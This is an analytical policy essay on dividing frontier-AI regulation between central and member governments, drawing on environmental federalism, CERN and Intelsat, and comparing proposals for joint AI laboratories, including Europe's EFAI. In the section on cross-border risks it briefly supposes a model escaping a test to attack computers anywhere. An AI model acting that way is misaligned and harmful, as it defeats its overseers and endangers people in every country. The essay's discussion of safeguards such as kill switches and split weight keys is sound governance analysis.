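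Congress moved towards a compromise more slowly. The June draft, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers with the three-year bar on state laws. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, takes its rules for frontier developers from that draft. The duties it imposes increase with the size of the developer and include independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

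The bill would stop states from adding requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of the California and New York laws. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). State laws remain in force for now. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place.

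### Do members really race to the bottom?

Supporters of central regulation often warn of a race to the bottom, in which members relax their rules to attract business and end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. The best measurements of this effect come from environmental policy, because states and counties have enforced similar rules side by side for decades.

Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, separates two often-confused claims, that competition may make rules laxer and that laxer rules may make people worse off. The legal scholar Richard Revesz accepted that the first could be true but disputed the second. If a state's residents breathe the pollution and also get the jobs, they can weigh the two and may reasonably choose a weaker rule. This argument works only if most of the pollution stays in the state.

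American states do much of the work of enforcing federal pollution law. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, compared each state's yearly enforcement of the air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000 with that of the states it competed with for investment. In a race to the bottom, a state should relax its enforcement when it is stricter than its competitors and ignore them when it is already laxer. Konisky found that states did respond to their competitors' enforcement, but sometimes by raising their own to match.

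The study measures enforcement, so it does not estimate extra pollution. States can also change their enforcement at the same time for reasons other than competition, such as a change in federal funding, and statistical controls may not account for all of these. A companion paper, Konisky's *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), found that states that seemed more vulnerable to competition did not compete more, which also counts against the simple theory.

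Later evidence is less reassuring. Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* examined 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and did find the lopsided pattern. For mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents. The study covers a longer period and a different mix of laws, so it does not simply overturn the 2007 result. Together, the studies suggest that races happen in some industries and periods but not others.

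All of this competition took place above a federal minimum. American frontier AI regulation has no such minimum today, so states could in principle go lower. Many states have also chosen to treat federal pollution standards as a maximum, by passing laws that forbid their own agencies from regulating more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021) found in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* that economic competition between states helped these laws spread.

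### Dirtier water across the border

The evidence is more consistent for harm that spreads beyond the territory of the government responsible. The US Clean Water Act lets the federal government authorise a state to run its own permit and enforcement programme. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, tested whether rivers were dirtier downstream of states with this authority. Sigman compared readings from the same monitoring points over time, so that permanent differences between rivers would not affect the result.

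Water quality downstream of authorised states was about 4 per cent worse, at an estimated cost of $17 million a year. That is small for a country the size of the United States, and local control might be worth more. States also chose when to seek authority, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the effect.

A 2017 study by Molly Lipscomb and Mushfiq Mobarak used a sharper test. Brazil frequently split its counties to create new ones, so a stretch of river in the middle of a county could end up near a border a few years later. Lipscomb and Mobarak combined the changing maps with thousands of water readings. In an early version of the study, pollution rose by 2.3 per cent for every kilometre closer to the point where a river left a county, and by 18.6 per cent per kilometre in the last five. This pattern is consistent with counties caring less about pollution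 that flows to their neighbours.

However, the same early version found that decentralisation had a net effect close to zero on pollution in Brazil's rivers, because the new counties also brought more local government money, which offset the damage at the borders. The border effect could include some ordinary growth, since counties did not split at random and a new county town may bring people and sewage to sparsely populated places.

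Air pollution follows a similar pattern. *Transboundary pollution and the selective enforcement of environmental policy* (2013) found that American plants near state borders broke the Clean Air Act more often. *Downwind and Out* found that major polluters tended to be where the wind carried their emissions out of the county or state.

### When a strict rule spreads

The strictest member of a federation sometimes leads the others. California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did, so Congress let it keep setting stricter standards and, in 1977, allowed other states to copy them, which more than a dozen did. Carmakers had to meet California's rules to sell in a very large market, and building one clean version of a car was often cheaper than building two versions. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". He found something similar in Europe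 in the 1980s, when Germany, whose manufacturers already built cleaner cars for the American market, pushed the European Community towards tighter limits.

Unlike rules on river pollution, car standards apply where the product is sold. A chemical plant can escape a strict state's water rules by moving upstream, but a carmaker that moves its factory to Nevada must still meet California's standards for the cars it sells in California. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* examines how these standards spread between countries, where exporters have a reason to favour rules that match those of their main markets.

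A member state with strict rules needs a market too valuable for companies to give up, and in a federation it also needs the federal government's permission. In June 2025, Congress and the president revoked the federal approval for California's plan to phase out new petrol cars, and California sued.

States regulating frontier AI have followed this upward pattern more than they have raced to the bottom. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois followed with its own bill. Safety plans that developers publish for California can also be read in Texas and France, so other governments benefit without passing laws of their own. California could have protected the several leading developers based there, but it sued one of the largest instead. Colorado made the clearest retreat, which came after lawsuits by a company and the federal government rather than a competing offer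 from another state. This evidence is limited to a handful of states over two years. Their laws also mostly require documents, which cost companies of this size little, and costlier rules might produce more competition between states.

### What this predicts for AI risks that cross borders

These findings suggest sorting AI rules by where the harm falls and whether a company can avoid the rule by moving. If a hiring tool discriminates against applicants in one country, that country's voters suffer and can demand action. If a finished model is dangerous, the government of a large market can set conditions for its sale there, and the developer may find it easiest to meet them everywhere. The developer might instead withhold the model from that market, which is a more realistic threat in AI than in cars because the leading models come from so few companies.

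Members are most likely to neglect dangers that arise where a company trains or tests a model. A thief who copies weights from a badly guarded site can use them against any country, and a model that escapes a test can attack computers anywhere. Suppose a security rule would cost the member hosting the site 6 units and prevent 21 units of expected harm, spread evenly over seven members. The host would avoid only 3 units of harm, so it would have no selfish reason to adopt the rule, although the federation would gain 15 overall. If all the harm fell on the host, it would adopt the rule without outside pressure.

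The river studies support the direction of this prediction but not its size. Sigman's 4 per cent is an average for pollution that a river gradually dilutes and officials downstream can measure. A stolen model does not become weaker with distance, and other members may not know about the theft. Competition for data centres, which already involves large subsidies, gives hosts a further reason not to check developers' security too closely. But a leading developer would be the obvious suspect after a disaster and has its own reasons to protect model weights that cost billions to produce.

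### Central or member-level rules?

The strongest case for central regulation rests on these cross-border harms and a shortage of skilled people. Few specialists can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and 27 national teams would compete for them. Sigman lists economies of scale in expertise among the usual reasons for central control. A central body can also negotiate with developers on behalf of a whole market, and in the United States only the federal government can contribute intelligence about foreign hackers. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues for a proper federal law because, without one, the government has been caught by surprise and has improvised, using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving the affected company no due process.

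The best argument for letting members regulate is that the centre may be wrong or unwilling to act. The US government spent 2026 trying to weaken state rules without a federal law to replace them. If its 2025 attempt had succeeded, neither California's law nor New York's would have been enforceable. Members can also try different rules and learn which work. Central officials may know less about local conditions or find it politically hard to treat places differently. A second regulator is especially useful when the first belongs to a government that is also building AI.

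A strong central minimum, with members free to add stricter protections, would keep much of the benefit of both central and member control. The centre would control security at training sites and tests of dangerous abilities, where neglect by one member endangers the rest. The EU has such a minimum but mostly forbids stricter national rules for models, so its members cannot easily compensate if the AI Office is too lenient. In the United States, some states regulate frontier AI but there is no federal minimum, which leaves a gap if a developer moves its riskiest work to a state without a frontier law.

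Trahan's floor preemption is close to this design, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose federal law required developers to report incidents confidentially and California required them to publish the details. Publication might help defenders repair their systems or help attackers find the flaw, so lawyers could argue for years over which law is more protective. Congress could avoid many such disputes by letting a state law stand unless a developer shows that it cannot obey both that law and the federal one.

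## Designs for a joint AI laboratory

Members that build a laboratory together need internal rules as well as outside regulation. They have to agree on where to put it, who pays, how they vote, who holds the model weights and who can stop the work. Several groups have drafted such rules for AI, and most of these drafts borrow from CERN or from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

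### CERN: equal votes and unequal bills

Twelve countries signed CERN's convention in 1953. It gives each member one vote on the governing council and sets contributions by national income, with a ceiling of 25 per cent per member. In the first years Britain and France each paid 23.84 per cent, West Germany 17.70 and Italy 10.20. The other eight members together paid about 24 per cent, but their eight votes were exactly the two-thirds majority needed to pass a budget, so on paper they could have spent the large members' money without their consent.

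CERN's members have equal votes, but in practice a large member could threaten to leave. Governments commit to CERN for at least seven years and may then withdraw, as Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues note in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. Equal votes are also easier to accept when no member can keep the results for itself. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so a member that loses a vote still gets the science. A joint AI laboratory could copy CERN's contribution formula, which spares members a yearly argument over how much each should pay, but it could not safely apply the publication rule to a model that writes cyberattacks.

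The negotiations that created CERN were more hard-headed than its reputation as a peace project dreamed up by scientists after the war suggests. The American physicist Isidor Rabi put the idea to a UNESCO conference in Florence in June 1950. The historian John Krige has argued that Washington wanted to strengthen Western European science and tie West Germany to it without spreading military know-how. Early supporters had also considered a shared nuclear reactor. But Britain and France already had atomic programmes, and the planners settled on accelerators, which were expensive and prestigious but had little military use. Governments pooled the part of nuclear science that they could safely share. Frontier AI looks more like the reactor than the accelerators because it has military uses.

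Physicists also disagreed about how ambitious CERN should be. Niels Bohr and several British colleagues preferred to start small and build on existing laboratories, while its promoters wanted one of the largest accelerators in the world. As a compromise, CERN's theory group worked at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen until 1957, and the laboratory built a smaller machine alongside the large one. Britain did not sign the provisional agreement of 1952 and sent only observers until the full convention was ready.

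Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland each offered a site for CERN, and the provisional council chose Geneva in October 1952. Local opponents then forced a referendum, which the laboratory's supporters won by 16,539 votes to 7,332.

CERN almost lost its single site in the 1960s, when its members planned to build their next accelerator at a second laboratory and several countries competed to host it. Britain pulled out of the project in 1968. John Adams, who led the project, broke the deadlock by proposing to build the machine beside the existing laboratory, and the members agreed in 1971. A new AI laboratory could not settle a dispute this way, because it would not already have a shared site.

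### Intelsat: votes for the biggest user

The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone. Instead, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build one with other countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how Intelsat worked.

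Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The agreement gave COMSAT, the American member, 61 per cent of the votes (Forethought's figure is 60.1). All later members together could take at most 17 per cent, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share therefore could not fall below 0.61 × 0.83, or just over half.

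The allies were protected on fourteen important decisions, for which the United States needed 12.5 per cent of the votes in addition to its own. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European government had to agree. But on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. The three non-European allies could then supply all the votes the United States lacked, so Europe alone could delay these decisions but not block them.

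The expiring veto deals well with members who hold out for better terms, but it would be a bad rule for releasing an AI model. A government with a real safety objection would lose its veto after two months, whether or not anyone had fixed the fault. A joint laboratory could use the expiring veto for budgets and building contracts, but not for decisions on release.

Intelsat also divided work better than most joint projects. A member's firms were to receive contracts in proportion to its investment only if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system and bought the satellites, so there was one integrator. The drawbacks were that American firms won most of the work and that COMSAT was also the largest shareholder.

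Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had promised to negotiate again in return for quick and favourable terms. Talks began in 1969, a compromise from Japan and Australia led to a text in 1971, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

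A joint project that claims a monopoly can unintentionally push a capable member into building a rival. Intelsat's interim agreements ruled out separate regional systems. When France and Germany needed a rocket for their Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed to launch them only as experiments that would not compete with Intelsat. This condition strengthened the French case for building Ariane.

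### Two constitutions for an AI laboratory

Two of the AI proposals are detailed enough to compare rule by rule. Petropoulos and colleagues wrote one for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and adopted "CERN for AI", a phrase Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had used. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the other, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Here AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and describes his proposal as tentative, saying many of its details are probably wrong.

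| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| First members | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| Site | A central hub for staff, with computing hubs in member countries | Half the computing in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Funding | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, governments and companies | Members buy shares: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other founders together |
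| Voting | Partly weighted by investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions | By shareholding; major decisions need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders |
| Weights | Full members can use the most sensitive models; partial members get only lower-security ones | Encrypted, with a part held by each founder; two thirds must agree to unlock them |
| Safety authority | The members' board, advised by independent experts | Members vote on release and deployment; founders' leaders have access to kill switches |

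The Petropoulos design is strongest on the division of work. Governments would set strategy and appoint the director but would have no say over individual research programmes, because they might favour those that help their own industries. Programme directors would choose partners on merit. The laboratory would spend at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget on basic research into how models work and how to make them reliable. This rule addresses members' tendency to underfund research that everyone can use.

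It also has a plan for changing its own rules. Members would agree in advance on thresholds of AI capability and on the extra checks each would trigger, such as security clearances for staff or another layer of approval before release. As with the loser's compensation at ITER, agreeing early helps because members are more likely to accept a strict rule before they know whose project it will delay.

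Under this design, countries would still compete to host the central hub and the data centres that absorb about €25 billion of the budget, though hosts might have to pay extra. Safety oversight would also be limited. Independent experts would audit the laboratory and advise on the release of its models, but a board of governments that have paid for results would make the final decision, and the board would have no formal external overseer. ITER's members accepted a regulator that could refuse them permission. Members of a joint AI laboratory could do the same by giving an outside body a veto over the largest training runs.

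Petropoulos and colleagues recommend that the laboratory take the legal form of a joint undertaking like EuroHPC, which started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A treaty organisation like CERN would take years to set up. But EuroHPC had trouble recruiting, which it blamed on its small administration and a shortage of specialists, and it had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. Its founders had also chosen to apply the EU's own staff rules. An AI laboratory would need different rules to compete for researchers.

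### What a 52 per cent vote buys

MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join otherwise. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Its allies' influence depends on the rule for major decisions, which include releasing the weights, deploying a model and choosing the principles the model must follow.

The two-thirds part of that rule depends on how shares are counted. The United States and the other founders together hold 67 per cent of the shares, barely over two thirds. Companies can buy up to 23 per cent, but their shares carry no votes. If companies buy the full 23 per cent and those shares are left out of the count, the United States' 52 per cent of the shares becomes 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, of the votes, and it no longer needs an ally to reach two thirds. The allies could then block a decision only through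 the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that requirement, so under its wording the allies could lose their veto as companies bought shares. One sentence could fix this, but governments would have to notice the omission before signing.

The physical safeguards matter more, because they are meant to work even if the United States breaks the treaty. If the key is split among nine founders and six are needed to unlock the weights, then under the invented figures from the earlier example, thieves would have about a one-in-a-million chance each year of rebuilding the key, and members would unlock the weights 99 per cent of the time when they should. Letting any founder use a kill switch alone also avoids the danger that a unanimity rule will keep a dangerous model running.

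Both safeguards are weaker once the model is in use, because half of the chips that decrypt and run it would be in the United States. A government that seized the building might also be able to disconnect the switch before anyone used it. Forethought therefore says that the weights should be split "if technically feasible".

The proposal also copies Intelsat's two stages. An interim treaty would last until 2045 or until five years after the laboratory builds AGI, whichever comes first, and the members would then negotiate permanent terms. At Intelsat, the second negotiation favored the allies. With AGI, it could easily favor the country that controls half the machines and most of the votes, because that country may need its partners much less once the system exists. Fearon's warning about partners that grow stronger after a deal applies here. Allies that accept the bargain should assume that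 the permanent terms will be no better than the interim ones.

### Looser designs for Europe and the middle powers

CAIRNE, a network of European AI researchers founded as CLAIRE in 2018, proposes a more academic version of a CERN for AI. Scientists from across Europe would spend limited periods at a publicly funded central hub with large computers, then take their work back to a network of national centres. This would keep the expensive machines together while giving many countries a visible part, as CERN does with visiting physicists. The design suits open research but would help much less with a model too dangerous to publish, because short-term visitors are hard to vet and Urenco's secret designs leaked through a visitor who had access to them.

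*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have real AI strengths but cannot reach the frontier alone. It argues that without a coalition, these countries must either rely on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers can cut them off or change the terms, or do without and fall behind. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so the coalition might persuade some who left to return.

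The computing would come from machines that members already have, are planning or could soon build. Members would share the costly first stage of training and pursue research directions where scale matters less. They would also target industries that need reliable models and will pay for them. Using existing machines avoids a long contest over a new site, but it brings back the problem of scattered chips unless members can train one model across several sites. If each country ran its own copy of the finished model, as the OECD post on mid-sized economies suggests, the weights would be harder to guard.

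Neither plan depends on American consent, an advantage since the export controls of June 2026, but both depend on money. Abecassis and colleagues think pooled computing could produce frontier models within a few years, but concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

### A laboratory with a monopoly

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most far-reaching design in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The consortium would do its research under secure conditions, with collective funding, and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build narrower systems. The proposal sets out principles more than procedures, so members would still have to negotiate where to put the laboratory and how to divide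 the votes.

If a joint laboratory has competitors, its members will be afraid to pause, however good their voting rules and other procedures are. If it has a monopoly, it can pause without losing its lead, though the work would be delayed. Intelsat for AGI proposes a milder version of monopoly. Members would need the laboratory's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations. Non-member countries that respected the same limit would get a share of the profits, cheap access to models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI products.

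A large EU gigafactory with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have to run nonstop for more than nine months to reach that limit, so most of Europe's planned computing could proceed without permission. The limit would bind the American and Chinese companies that have far bigger sites, and it would have to change as better methods let developers do more with less computation.

Because the laboratory would have a monopoly, no rival could do better if its safety culture were poor, and whoever controlled it would control the most powerful technology in the world. MacAskill's main hesitations include this concentration of power, bureaucracy and the novelty of the arrangement. He expects an international project to reduce racing compared with regulated private companies, but to make abuse of power easier. He expects it to place more checks on any one country than an American government project would,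 but to make decisions more slowly and be harder to secure. On balance he favours the international project, though he says he is not confident.

### Three objections

The United States shared its lead in satellite communications through Intelsat, even though it had a large technical advantage and faced no serious pressure from its allies. Intelsat is therefore a counterexample to the common doubt that a leading country would ever share its lead. But the United States had particular reasons for sharing. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the contest for world opinion, and it needed other countries to build or permit the ground stations. It also kept a majority of the votes, and its armed forces used separate satellites, whereas a joint AI laboratory would be developing the military technology itself.

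MacAskill replies that the United States depends on its allies more today than it did then. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential parts. They could offer secure supplies in return for a seat, or threaten to withhold them. He admits that many of the threats he lists are far outside what governments would now consider, and expects them to become realistic only if leaders believe that AGI is close. Washington's export controls in June 2026 moved in the other direction. The objection holds for now, but the allies' position in the chip supply chain gives them leverage if governments' attitudes change.

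A second worry is that sharing spreads dangerous technology. More members mean more staff to vet, more networks to defend and more governments with a motive to copy the weights. Both drafts share votes and access but keep the files locked, one through tiers of membership and the other through split keys. These rules protect the weights better than they protect ideas. Encryption can't stop researchers from taking home a better training method they remember, and many researchers will return home from a laboratory that recruits from twenty countries.

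The third objection is that a joint laboratory without a monopoly adds another competitor to the race. Suppose the leading developer is twelve months ahead of the next and could use that time for safety testing. A joint laboratory eighteen months behind the leader would not change this, but one only six months behind would halve the time available. The objection therefore gets stronger as the laboratory catches up. This is awkward for supporters, who ask for money on the promise of catching up. MacAskill even suggests that allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" and cut corners on safety unless the United States lets them in. Such a threat works only if people believe it, and preparing to carry it out would speed up the race.

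The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* argues that a European laboratory set up as a public-private non-profit would escape the pressure to "release or perish" and could concentrate on reliability. That is plausible while the laboratory is young, but its funders would eventually want results, and governments under pressure at home can be as impatient as investors.

### Europe's own attempt

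In November 2025, France, Germany and the European Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative. They wanted it to be the world's best-funded non-profit effort of its kind and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the plan and named five things the founders had to settle first: a precise mission, a way of sharing resources, security for sensitive research, a leader with both scientific and political skill, and governance that did not depend on consensus. In February 2026, the founders had still not decided on the initiative's funding, location or leadership.

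Without waiting for a joint laboratory, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, was running its own €125 million contest to find teams that could build new frontier laboratories. The sum is tiny by the field's standards, but one government could commit it without the other members' agreement. Such a contest can help a joint project by showing which teams are good before the members have to choose. But it can also give a member a team of its own to defend, much as the bidders' own telescopes became a reason to split the Square Kilometre Array.

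A European competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, took another approach to sharing. It invited teams to train a large open model on EuroHPC's supercomputers and required the model to work in the EU's official languages. This requirement gives every member something to show its voters without a site or a contract in each country. Good text is scarce in the smaller languages, and gathering it leaves a team less time for other work. But the requirement burdens the project less than most other ways of giving each member a share, because one model can learn two dozen languages on one machine and the computing doesn't have to be split among two dozen sites.

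On 2 December 2026, seven governments and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at a technology summit in Paris. It appears to be the same plan under a new name, with Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joining France and Germany. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit research laboratory that will look beyond today's large language models to projects too slow for venture capital and too demanding for universities. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

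The laboratory would open about a year and a half after the first announcement. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, a budget that would have paid for a leading model in November 2025 will pay for less than a sixth of one when the laboratory opens. The founders can defend their choice of new research directions on this ground alone, because they could not win by competing on scale.

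The first stage has a little more than €1 billion in funding. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The Centre estimates that a CERN for AI would need at least €10 billion a year. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million chip-hours a year on public machines, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If these are H100s running at the efficiency assumed earlier, the laboratory could pass the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk in under four weeks and do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations in a year. That is enough for serious experiments but too little to match the largest American training runs.

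The location of those hours affects how large a model the laboratory can train. If the seven countries each supply an equal share on their own machines, the laboratory will have about 1,600 chips at each site, and its researchers will have to fit their experiments to the smallest site. If the countries instead buy the hours at one or two sites, the laboratory can train much larger models. A pledge counted in hours makes members' contributions easy to compare, but it does not specify where the chips will be.

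EFAI's founders plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that needs only three member states and a decision by the Commission. Seven willing governments can therefore start without the other twenty, and Élysée reports that the Commission will speed up the approval. The members must still agree on statutes that name a seat in one of the participating countries and set out voting rules. The Commission normally has no vote in an EDIC, but it can veto the use of money from EU programmes that it manages.

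Relying on private partners for most of the initial funding also risks conflicts of interest. Both drafts of a constitution deny companies a vote, and Petropoulos and colleagues would limit them to advice. Schwarz Digits may also bid for a gigafactory, and AMD sells chips, so each could gain from the laboratory's decisions about where to run its computing and which chips to use. The statutes could exclude both companies from those decisions.

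The laboratory must also decide what to keep secret. The Centre for Future Generations had seen the earlier initiative as the place for security-sensitive work with both civilian and military uses, whereas EFAI's founders stress open science. Publishing everything would settle the dispute over custody as it did at CERN, since every member would have every result, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once it was published. A laboratory can do both kinds of work if it decides before training which models it will publish and keeps the others under stricter control, but somebody must have the authority to decide that a project needs that control.

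The AI Act's exemption for scientific research would probably prevent the AI Office from overseeing much of EFAI's work before release. The seven governments could fill the gap in the statutes by naming an outside body that must approve the largest training runs. They are unlikely to find a better time to do this, because no member has a model to protect yet.
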